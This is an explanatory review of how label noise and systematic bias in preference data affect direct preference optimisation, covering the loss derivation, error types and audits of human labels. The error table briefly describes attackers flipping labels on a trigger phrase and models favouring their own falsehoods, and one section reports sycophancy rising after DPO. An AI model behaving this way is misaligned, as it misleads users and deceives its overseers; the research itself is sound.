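# Label noise and systematic bias in preference data, and their effect on direct preference optimisation

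## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and the clean-label assumption

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label marking one response as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate scoring model on the comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores. DPO skips both steps and adjusts the language model directly, with an ordinary loss function, to make the better response in each pair more probable relative to the worse one.

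Preference labels are not always right. People misclick, get tired, disagree with each other and favour long or flattering answers, and the AI models that now supply many of the labels have consistent biases too. Some of these errors cancel out in a large dataset, but those that consistently favour the same kind of answer do not, and a model trained on more data learns them more thoroughly. To tell the two kinds of error apart, one needs to know what the derivation of the DPO loss assumes about labels.

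DPO remains a common step in the post-training of open models, which turns a model trained on raw text into an assistant. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes using DPO after supervised fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports running it after reinforcement learning, and *Ministral 3* (2026) reports finishing post-training with an online variant, which draws fresh responses from the model as it trains. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert calls DPO a path to a solid model but not to the best one, and suspects that most laboratories have the engineering resources for methods with higher peak performance.

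### How a preference pair comes about

In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the developer starts with a model already trained on example answers to follow instructions. The developer samples two responses to the same prompt from this model and records which one a labeller prefers. The prompt x, the chosen response y_c and the rejected response y_r form a preference pair. In practice, many developers reuse public datasets, so the responses often come from a different model than the one being trained.

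Comparisons are useful because people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. They also provide information that raw text does not about which of a model's possible behaviours its developers want. For example, a model should know about a misconception that half the population holds, but it should not assert that misconception in half of its answers.

Much of the current preference data involves no human labeller. *Apertus 1.5* kept the prompts of a public dataset, discarded its responses and labels, and generated new responses with 24 models of very different sizes. An AI judge, meaning a language model prompted to assess responses, then scored each response from one to five for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The response with the highest average became the chosen one and the response with the lowest became the rejected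 one. *Jais 2* (2026), which covers a family of Arabic-centred models, assembled more than 200,000 pairs and used a frontier model to criticise the answers and supply the preferred response. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses no judge for part of its data. It takes the chosen response from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion, on the assumption that the larger model writes better. In standard DPO, each of these labels enters the loss as one bit, regardless of how it was produced.

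### From a reward to a loss

The derivation begins with a model of how labels arise. Suppose that every response y to a prompt x has a reward score r(x, y), a number for how good it is. The Bradley-Terry model makes the chance of preferring one response a function of the difference between two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, or sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Two responses with equal rewards each win half of the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of being preferred, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The predictions depend only on differences in reward, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them.

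RLHF then looks for the language model π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref, as the average of log(π / π_ref) over the responses that π produces. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards responses for which the reward estimates are unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

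This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives step by step. Writing out the KL divergence and dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation, over π, of the average of

log [ π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ].

If the denominator were a probability distribution, this average would itself be a KL divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions coincide. The denominator does not sum to one, but dividing it by its own sum over all responses, Z(x), repairs that. Since Z(x) does not depend on π, the division does not affect which π is best. The optimum is therefore

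π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The optimal model is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If two responses are equally probable under the reference model and their rewards differ by 1, the optimal model produces the higher-reward response about 7.4 times as often as the other when β = 0.5, and about 22,000 times as often when β = 0.1.

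The formula is of little direct use, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and nobody can compute it. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round instead. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and the term β log Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. What is left is the margin:

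m = β log [ π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ] − β log [ π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ].

The probability of the observed label is now σ(m). Choosing the model that makes the observed labels as probable as possible means minimising, on average over the pairs,

−log σ(m).

This is the DPO loss. The margin m is the reward gap implied by the language model, so no separate reward model is needed. A positive margin means that training has raised the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so m is zero for every pair and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Because the loss depends only on a difference, the probability of the chosen response can fall during training, as Lambert points out, if that of the rejected response falls faster.

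### What a single label does

The gradient of the loss shows how one pair changes the model:

∇loss = −σ(−m) · β · [ ∇log π(y_c|x) − ∇log π(y_r|x) ].

A training step moves against the gradient, so it pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The strength of this push is weighted by σ(−m), the probability that the current model assigns to the opposite label. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, which falls to about 0.05 if the margin reaches 3 and rises to about 0.95 if it reaches −3. Rafailov and colleagues describe this as extra weight for pairs that the model's implicit reward puts in the wrong order, and report that a version without the weight can make the language model degenerate.

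With correct labels this weighting is sensible, because it concentrates training on pairs the model has not yet learned. If a label is wrong and the model has already learned the right preference from other pairs, the mislabelled pair has a negative margin. At m = −3 its weight σ(−m) is about twenty times that of a correctly labelled pair at m = 3. A correctly labelled pair that the model has not yet learned gets the same weight if it has the same margin, and nothing else in the formula distinguishes the two.

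### The parts of the clean-label assumption

The derivation of DPO assumes clean labels, meaning that every label is an independent draw from one Bradley-Terry model of the preference one wants to learn. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, give this reliance on an underlying sampling model as the reason to worry about noisy data. The assumption combines several claims, and each can fail while the others hold.

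DPO assumes that all labellers share a single reward function r(x, y), which depends on the prompt x and the response y but not on the person comparing the responses. If half of the labellers want brief answers and the other half want detailed ones, DPO fits a compromise in which length hardly matters, even though every labeller cares about it a great deal.

Labels must also follow the logistic curve, which rules out even some simple kinds of random error. Suppose a labeller always knows that A is better than B and B is better than C, but clicks the wrong button one time in ten. This person picks the better option 90% of the time, whether comparing A with B, B with C, or A with C. Under the Bradley-Terry model the reward gaps add up, so if A beats B and B beats C 90% of the time, A should beat C almost 99% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce all three of the labeller's rates. *Residual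 Reward Models* (2025), a work on robot learning, contrasts two simulated teachers in the same way. One follows the Bradley-Terry model and is unreliable only on close comparisons, while the other makes mistakes at a fixed rate on easy and hard comparisons alike, and so produces labels "that no reward function can explain".

The loss also requires the labels to be independent, because it adds up the pairs as separate pieces of evidence. If one contractor misreads the guidelines and labels 5,000 pairs accordingly, all 5,000 wrong labels come from the same mistake, and further pairs from that contractor will not correct it.

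Finally, only quality may influence the labeller. Labels can violate this condition and still follow a Bradley-Terry model, as in a synthetic experiment in *ABC-Align* (2026). The true reward there is a weighted sum of a response's features, w·x, while a biased teacher uses (w + μv)·x, where v is a fixed direction and μ is the strength of the bias. The teacher's labels come from a Bradley-Terry model with this biased reward, so DPO can fit them well, and neither a low loss nor good accuracy on held-out labels from the same teacher would reveal the bias. Some developers therefore change the data. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, the team dropped every pair in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to limit length bias.

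### Chance in labels is not the same as error

DPO assumes that preference labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which they are random, so a label that favours the lower-reward response is not necessarily an error. With a reward gap of 1, the lower-reward response wins 27% of comparisons. If the higher-reward response won every such comparison in a dataset, DPO would infer a much larger gap than the true one.

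*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences in simulated robot control, separates the randomness in the Bradley-Terry model from labelling mistakes. One of its simulated teachers draws its answers from the Bradley-Terry model and makes no mistakes. Another always identifies the better option but reverses its answer with probability 0.1. The algorithms tested often did poorly with either teacher, so even randomness that fits the model impairs learning, at least with the limited number of labels in those experiments.

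An observer often cannot tell from a single label whether it has been reversed. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) calculated in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that, if the observer knows the true reward gap d and considers reversed and faithful labels equally likely beforehand, the best possible guess is wrong with probability 1 / (1 + e^|d|). This is 27% for a gap of 1 and 5% for a gap of 3. Identifying every reversed label among n pairs requires gaps that grow in proportion to log n, which is about 11.5 for 100,000 pairs. Few real comparisons are likely to have gaps that large.

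A hard label doesn't record the strength of a preference, so a 60% preference and a 99% preference can receive the same label. *Ministral 3* avoids this by replacing the winner and loser labels with the probabilities that a reward model assigns to each response. How much this helps depends on how accurate those probabilities are.

### Wrong by what standard?

A label can only be wrong relative to some standard. Suppose one explanation of a tax rule is short and correct, while another is longer and friendlier but gets a detail wrong. If three out of five lay readers prefer the longer one, a label favouring it is right by the majority's standard but wrong by a tax lawyer's. One of those three readers might also choose differently a week later, in which case the label did not reflect a stable preference of that reader.

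Each standard has limits. A majority vote counts minority tastes as errors and cannot detect a bias that most people share. Experts settle questions of fact better than questions of style. Asking the same person twice reveals inconsistency but not a steady bias. Experimenters often treat the scores of a gold reward model as the true preference because this lets them count errors exactly. Lee and colleagues used a known reward function for this reason, since nobody can directly observe a person's own reward function. However, the results then describe agreement with the chosen scorer, and a scorer trained on human labels may have inherited their biases.

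### Kinds of label error

The table below lists the main kinds of error. In the table, an error "averages out" if training on more and more pairs leads to the same ranking of responses as error-free labels would. Most pairs receive only one label, so DPO averages errors across similar pairs, through shared model parameters. Errors that average out still do harm. With a flip rate of 10%, a response that should win 95% of comparisons wins only 86%, so the fitted gap between responses shrinks and each label carries less information.

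| Kind of error | Definition | Example | Does it average out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flip | Chance reverses the label, with the same probability ε (the flip rate) for every pair | A labeller clicks the wrong button | Yes, if ε is below one half; the fitted gap shrinks |
| Difficulty-dependent noise | Errors are likelier when the two responses are close in quality | A tired reader guesses between two similar summaries | Yes, as long as the better response still wins more often than not |
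| Instance-dependent noise | The error probability depends on features of the particular pair | Labellers misjudge long code more often than short code | Only in part; gaps shrink unevenly, which can distort comparisons between kinds of response |
| Annotator inconsistency | Equivalent pairs get different labels, from different people or from one person at different times | A reader prefers bullet points on Monday and prose on Friday | One person's wavering does; lasting disagreement between people becomes a compromise |
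| Forced choice between equals | The labeller must pick a winner although neither response is better | Two correct one-word answers | Yes, if the pick is a coin toss; no, if it always falls on, say, the first response shown |
| Systematic bias | Errors lean the same way whenever a certain feature is present | The longer of two equally good answers usually wins | No; more data fixes the bias more firmly |
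| Self-labelling bias | The model in training, or an earlier version of it, favours its own mistakes or style when it judges | A model marks its own confident falsehood as the better answer | No; it can grow from one round of training to the next |
| Deliberate flip | Someone reverses labels on purpose | An attacker marks unsafe answers as chosen whenever a certain phrase appears | No; the attacker picks the pairs so that the errors reinforce each other |

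Difficulty-dependent noise and systematic bias are both special cases of instance-dependent noise, at opposite ends of its range. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates difficulty-dependent noise by raising the temperature of the Bradley-Terry model, which flattens the logistic curve so that close comparisons flip often and clear ones hardly ever. The labels in that experiment record which of two preferences is stronger, but the method also applies to ordinary pairs, where a higher temperature divides every reward gap by the same constant and so preserves the order of the responses.

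Systematic bias changes the preference order itself, and it can arise without a prejudiced labeller. In the pairs that *Olmo 3* took from a large and a small model, any consistent difference between the two models becomes part of the preference signal, even if it is unrelated to quality. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined one such difference, the tendency to agree with whatever the user says. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after the DPO stage. Training on the large-against-small pairs alone produced a higher rate than training on pairs ranked by an AI judge.

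## Audits of human labels: mistakes, disagreement and unstable answers

Researchers can estimate how often such errors occur by relabelling part of an existing dataset. Several groups have examined Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations released by the AI company Anthropic in 2022. For each conversation, a crowd worker chose between two possible responses from an AI assistant, looking for the more helpful one in the helpful part of the dataset and the safer one in the harmless part.

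### Relabelling Anthropic's data

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) began with an automatic check. They ran eight high-scoring reward models from RewardBench, a public leaderboard, on the dataset and counted how many ranked the chosen response above the rejected one for each pair. All eight did so on 37% of the pairs, four to seven on another 37%, one to three on 19%, and none on 7%. The last two groups make up slightly more than a quarter of the dataset.

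This does not mean that a quarter of the labels are wrong, because the reward models often disagreed with one another and were trained on other preference datasets, which may contain label errors too. The models also cannot mark two responses as equally bad. This matters most in the harmless part, where all eight models agreed with the human label on only 22% of the pairs, compared with 42% in the helpful part.

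Three of the researchers therefore relabelled 160 pairs by hand, 40 from each of the four groups. For each pair, they judged whether the chosen response was better, the rejected one was better, both were good or both were bad, and they wrote down their reasons. As in Anthropic's original procedure, they had no strict definition of "better".

Yeh and colleagues report in a 2025 position paper, *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, that a majority of the three annotators preferred the rejected response in 25% of the pairs and judged both responses bad in another 25%. All three gave different answers in fewer than 5% of the pairs. Agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

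These totals probably overstate the share of bad labels in the whole dataset. Pairs whose label no reward model supports make up 7% of the dataset, but a quarter of a sample with 40 pairs from each group. The position paper describes its 160 pairs as a random sample and does not mention the groups, but it most likely uses that same grouped sample, since the numbers of pairs and annotators match.

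Yeh and colleagues then went through the annotators' notes on three kinds of doubtful pair, shown in the table's columns, and identified six sources of unreliability. The first column covers only pairs where most of the annotators also opposed the original label.

| Source of unreliability | Label contradicts all eight reward models | Both responses judged bad | Annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
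| Plain mistake by the labeller | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria for a good response | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Same criteria, different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both responses harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both responses false or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Plain mistakes are easy to recognise. In one example, a user liked the idea of board games for a date and asked for other activities. The chosen response suggested board games again, while the rejected one suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together.

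The other sources are less clear-cut. A user who asks what to see in San Diego may prefer either Legoland or a shopping district, and the prompt does not show which. When someone asked for software that reads books aloud, one response named a product and the other first asked about the user's budget, so the better response depends on whether an annotator values speed or precision. Annotators can also look for the same quality but have different thresholds for it. Neither response to a question about meeting people in a new city was much use, so a strict annotator would call both bad, while a lenient one might find the chosen response slightly better.

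Where the annotators disagreed, subjectivity, criteria and thresholds together account for 94% of the cases and plain mistakes for only 2%. Plain mistakes are the most common cause where a label contradicts both the annotators and all eight reward models, but such pairs are rare. Even if 64% of the whole no-agreement group were plain mistakes, they would make up less than 5% of the dataset. The other groups also contain mistakes, which this method is less likely to find. All of these shares come from small numbers of pairs, so they indicate which causes are common but are not precise estimates.

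### Labels that contradict the rest of the dataset

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, audited the same dataset without outside scorers. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic-HH, each with the data in a different random order. For every pair, they subtracted the rejected response's reward from the chosen response's and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher even though they had trained on the opposite label.

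The size of the average gap indicates how clear a preference is. When a user asked for a singer's home address, the refusal scored 9.16 higher on average than the response that supplied one. When a user requested a running routine, both responses asked what kind the user wanted, and the average gap was 0.003. One label on a question about studying for a test had a gap of −5.86, giving the labelled preference a probability of less than 0.3% under the Bradley-Terry model.

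To check these gaps, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label a separate validation set. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest positive gaps, 54.4% of pairs with gaps near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest gaps.

Wang and colleagues also split the training data into ten equal parts, ordered by gap, and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two lowest parts predicted validation labels worse than random guessing would, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. When they reversed the labels in the two lowest parts and trained again, the predictions improved markedly. Reversing random labels would not have helped, so the labels in those parts fairly consistently ran opposite to the preferences in the rest of the dataset.

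This is good evidence that the dataset contains many reversed labels, but the 25% figure does not measure how many. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if every pair had a true reward gap of 1.1, about 25% of labels would favour the lower-reward response even with no labelling mistakes.

The audit has a more serious weakness when errors are systematic, because the ten models learn the patterns that most labels share. If most labellers favour long answers, the models will too, and the audit will flag careful labels for short, correct answers as suspect. Reversing those labels would strengthen the bias. GPT-4 offers some protection, but only where it does not share the labellers' bias.

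### The origin of the "20 to 40% noisy" figure

Papers on noisy preference data often repeat the claim that 20 to 40% of preference labels are noisy. The figure comes from *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which uses it to motivate an experiment with artificially corrupted labels. The paper defines a noisy preference as one that disagrees with the ground truth, such as a domain expert's judgement. Its evidence is a table of ten rates from earlier work, but seven of them come from three sources, none of which measured labels against a ground truth.

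The only rate for human labellers, 19 to 37%, comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). The labellers were 58 people, mostly graduate students, whom the study counts as experts, though Gao and colleagues describe them as crowd workers. They compared chatbots' answers to 80 open-ended questions. Two labellers agreed on 81% of comparisons when both named a winner, and on 63% when ties counted as a third possible answer, so they disagreed on 19% and 37%. Nobody established which labeller was wrong when they disagreed, or whether either was.

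The noise rates for AI judges assume that human labels are correct. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a large version of Google's PaLM 2 model picked the same summary of a Reddit post as the human labeller in 78.0% of cases, which gives a noise rate of 22%. The paper also cites an estimate that human labellers of those summaries agree with each other 73 to 77% of the time, so the model matched a person about as often as another person would have. The comparison slightly favours the model, because it was tested only on pairs where the human labeller had been confident.

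*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of models, gives two further rates, the accuracy with which reward models and GPT-4 predicted Meta's own held-out human labels. If a reward model gets a third of these labels wrong, the accuracy alone does not show whether the model is poor or the labels are hard to predict because people chose inconsistently.

| Labeller and data | Noise rate in the table by Gao and colleagues | What the source measured |
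|---|---|---|
| People, MT-Bench | 19 to 37% | Disagreement between two human labellers, without and with ties |
| AI judge, MT-Bench | 15 to 34% | GPT-4's disagreement with human labellers, without and with ties |
| AI judge, Chatbot Arena | 22 to 36% | GPT-4's disagreement with users' votes: 13% without ties, 36% with ties |
| AI judge, Reddit summaries | 22% | PaLM 2's disagreement with human labels |
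| AI judge, Anthropic-HH | 27.9 to 30.9% | PaLM 2's disagreement with human labels, for harmlessness and helpfulness |
| AI judge, Meta's data | Just over 41% | GPT-4's errors in predicting held-out human labels |
| Reward models, Meta's data | 35.5 to 36.8% | Reward models' errors in predicting held-out human labels |

The remaining three rates, for reward models on other datasets, lie between 21.3 and 34.8%. The table supports the claim that two labellers, human or artificial, commonly choose different responses in 20 to 40% of comparisons, but it does not establish that this share of labels is wrong.

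### From disagreement to error

Disagreement rates do contain some information about errors. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer and that two labellers each miss it with probability e, independently of each other. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate d is

d = 2e(1 − e), which gives e = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2.

Wang and colleagues cite an average agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. Under the formula, that 37% disagreement implies an error rate of about 24.5% for each side. They also cite 72.6% agreement among OpenAI's labellers, which implies an error rate of 16.4%. For MT-Bench, the 19% disagreement without ties implies an error rate of 10.6%. When ties are included, a label can be wrong in two ways, so the formula changes slightly. If both ways are equally likely, MT-Bench's 37% disagreement with ties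 implies an error rate of about 22%.

Treating the disagreement rate between two labellers as the error rate of each one overstates the noise. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs*, found that people and language models agreed on 57 to 76% of choices between Reddit summaries, and took this to mean roughly 25 to 45% noise. If the labellers err independently at the same rate e, they disagree at a rate of 2e(1 − e), which gives an error rate of 14 to 31%.

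When two labellers have different error rates, e₁ and e₂, they disagree at a rate of e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁e₂. If 15% of the human labels in a dataset are wrong, an AI judge that disagrees with 22% of them is wrong in only 10% of cases, and much of the disagreement comes from errors in the human labels.

All of these calculations unrealistically assume the same error rate on every pair. According to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the difference in win rate between the two chatbots grew. Errors are therefore likely to be concentrated on close pairs. In the most extreme case, labellers guess at random on 74% of pairs and are always right on the rest, so their disagreement rate and average error rate are both 37%. If errors are independent and no labeller does worse than chance on any pair, a disagreement rate of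 37% is compatible with any average error rate between 24.5% and 37%.

The assumption that labellers make errors independently matters more. Suppose all labellers always pick the longer response, and it is the worse one in 20% of pairs. They agree on every pair, including the 20% they get wrong. A high agreement rate therefore suggests that random errors are rare, but it does little to rule out shared biases.

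An error rate only makes sense when there is a right answer, but readers with different tastes can disagree without either being wrong. Judging how much of the disagreement comes from taste requires looking at what people disagree about.

### Why people disagree with each other

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets that had been public only in aggregated form. MultiPref contains 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. HelpSteer2 contains 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response from one to five for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues called a pair diverging if annotators favoured different responses, unless everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. They found that 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs,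 each response had at least one annotator who considered it significantly better.

The 39% is not comparable with a disagreement rate between two people, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one dissenter. Leaving ties aside, four annotators who each err independently on 12% of pairs would disagree on about 40% of all pairs. Ordinary carelessness could therefore produce this much disagreement, and the case against that explanation depends on what the annotators disagree about.

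Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes of divergence into ten categories. Three of them then applied the categories to 50 new pairs per dataset, with moderate agreement. A pair can have several causes, so the shares in the table add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
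| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response refuses and the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors or invented facts in a response | 14% | 24% |

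Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. For example, when asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and annotators disagreed about which answer was better. Labellers may prefer long answers on average but still differ considerably in how long they want them to be. An audit of disagreement can detect these differences, but a shared preference for length has to be measured separately.

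Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of the disagreements involve individual preferences, such as those about style, or an underspecified prompt. They contrast these with annotator errors. The last row of the table, which covers errors in the responses, is the hardest to classify. Annotators may disagree because one of them missed an invented fact, which is a mistake, or because one noticed it and considered it unimportant, which is a difference in standards.

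A smaller comparison suggests that many disagreements are about whether either response is better at all. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, gave 209 pairs of responses to highly educated staff with repeated training in annotation and to people hired from the general public. Each group could prefer either response or call them equal. The groups agreed in 70% of cases and chose opposite winners in only 4.5%. In the remaining 25.5%, one group preferred a response and the other called the two equal.

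If ties had not been allowed and the group that saw no difference had picked at random, half of those 25.5% would have become opposite labels. The rate of contradiction would have risen from 4.5% to about 17%, and pairs that both groups considered equal would have raised it further. Part of the apparent conflict in forced-choice data therefore comes from indifference.

Yan and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 85 pairs, mainly ones where the two human groups had disagreed. It matched the trained staff in 64% of cases and the outside annotators in 44%. They compare the 64% with the 70% from the first test and conclude that AI labels are less consistent with expert judgement than human labels. This does not follow, because the second sample consisted largely of contested pairs. Comparing GPT-4 with the outside annotators as substitutes for experts would require testing both on the same randomly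 drawn pairs.

### When one person gives different answers

Different tastes may explain why people disagree with each other, but they do not explain why the same person gives different answers to the same question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that researchers have worked hard on combining human judgements but done too little to check whether those judgements express preferences at all. They draw on research on surveys and decision-making.

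The first is the non-attitude, an answer from someone who holds no opinion. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times and found low correlations on several issues. Many respondents apparently had no view but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. The distribution of survey answers shifts considerably when "I don't know" is an option.

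A constructed preference, by contrast, is an opinion that a person forms while answering, from whatever comes to mind. People react differently to a treatment with a 90% survival rate than to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two rates describe the same outcome. They may also choose A over B and then give B the higher score when rating each on a scale. Such answers contain some information about what a person values, but they also depend on the wording and the situation.

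Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such instability in two datasets with ratings on a 100-point scale. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot responses, and PluriHarms contains annotators' ratings of how harmful prompts are. They used a language model's numerical representations of text to find similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, which is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores.

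In PRISM, 136 of 683 such comparisons (20%) were inconsistent, but the share for the median annotator was 56%. This gap can arise if some annotators rated many similar prompts consistently. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 comparisons (36%) were inconsistent. These came from 100 annotators but only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of the pairs one prompt was in fact more harmful than the other. For the three pairs with the same meaning, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. In the most extreme case, an annotator gave a harm score of 100 to one request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another that differed mainly in its technical wording.

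For PRISM, the researchers also examined 44 cases in which a person gave the same prompt and response different scores on different occasions. They classified 57% as non-attitudes, meaning they judged that the content gave no one a reason for a preference. One person rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed another 32% to constructed preferences. For instance, someone scored a neutral response about a celebrity's merits as a role model at 87 and later at 54, and such a response can seem fair at one moment and evasive at another. Most of the remaining cases looked like misunderstandings of the task. The exact proportions deserve little weight because the split between the first two categories depends on the researchers' judgement of the content.

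In DPO, an annotator with a non-attitude is forced to choose between responses they consider equal, and these choices average out if they are random. A person with a constructed preference might choose A over B in three out of four situations, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry reward gap of 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on this as a weak preference can be reasonable. The labels become biased when a feature of the interface, such as the wording of the instructions, is the same for every annotator and pushes them all in one direction.

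Ghafouri and colleagues present evidence from PluriHarms that less consistent annotators tend to rate prompts as less harmful. Annotators with below-median inconsistency gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher, on average, than the others did. When the researchers removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained little of the difference in consistency, so a developer could not have relied on them to screen out inconsistent annotators in advance.

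Some of the 18.6% may be due to chance, because with few annotators per prompt, removing some at random would also flip some majorities. The 13-point difference is better evidence of systematic bias, though part of it may be an effect of the scale. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary and will appear both strict and consistent. The researchers leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators improves the models trained on the data.

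Both datasets also contain scores, while DPO uses comparisons. A person in a generous mood may raise every score by 20 points and still rank any two responses in the same order. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two concrete responses can be easier than making an abstract judgement, especially when one response is clearly better. Their findings therefore do not directly show what share of preference labels is unstable. They are most concerning for labels on harm, political neutrality and similar questions of value, where people are least likely to have a settled view.

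### Noise or legitimate difference

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from these audits. Liang and colleagues attribute label noise to "inherent differences" in annotators' preferences, and look for a training loss with the same optimum for noisy labels as for clean ones. This assumes that each pair has a clean label and that individual annotators deviate from it by chance. Zhang and colleagues reject that assumption for most contested pairs, and treat dissenting labels as information about people with different preferences.

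There are good reasons to treat disagreement as noise. People who contradict their own earlier answers cannot be expressing a stable taste both times. In the MT-Bench study, labellers whose choice differed from GPT-4's saw its judgement afterwards. They considered it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. These labellers do not seem to have held their first choice very firmly, although a fluent argument can also persuade people of something false. Treating disagreement as noise is also practical, because a developer who trains a single model has to settle on some behaviour for each prompt, even if users would like different ones.

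The opposing argument is that much of the disagreement between annotators is not random error. Random mistakes should be spread across all kinds of pair, but the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues read were mostly about length, format, taste and the meaning of vague prompts. A majority vote hides these disagreements. When they trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the models favoured one response on contested pairs about as strongly as on pairs where annotators agreed, even when training included every individual label and not just the majority's choice.

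*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in Malaysia, where the question of when the country became independent has two defensible answers: 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Twenty participants from different ethnic groups judged responses to 107 prompts on locally sensitive subjects. Three participants saw each prompt and marked each of three responses as acceptable or not. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses each had the approval of at least two participants. A procedure that keeps only the most popular response would discard the other approved responses.

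The participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each had accepted every response with 65% probability, regardless of its content, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The observed 79% therefore reflects how readily participants accepted responses and does not demonstrate shared cultural viewpoints. The written justifications, in which participants explained their choices in local and practical terms, are better evidence of such viewpoints. Also, a preference label records only which response someone prefers, and everyone can prefer the same response even when both are acceptable.

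The relabelling of Anthropic-HH suggests that both views are right, but about different pairs. A label that contradicts every reward model and a fresh panel of annotators is usually a plain mistake. Where annotators split, plain mistakes are rare, and differences in taste, criteria and strictness account for nearly all cases. A single noise rate for a whole dataset therefore mixes mistakes with disagreements.

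Asking people again would help to separate firm preferences from slips and from answers given without a real opinion, because firm preferences recur more reliably. But a repeated answer may only reflect a particular reading of the question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. All three would answer consistently, and the remedy would be clearer instructions rather than a model that accommodates three groups.

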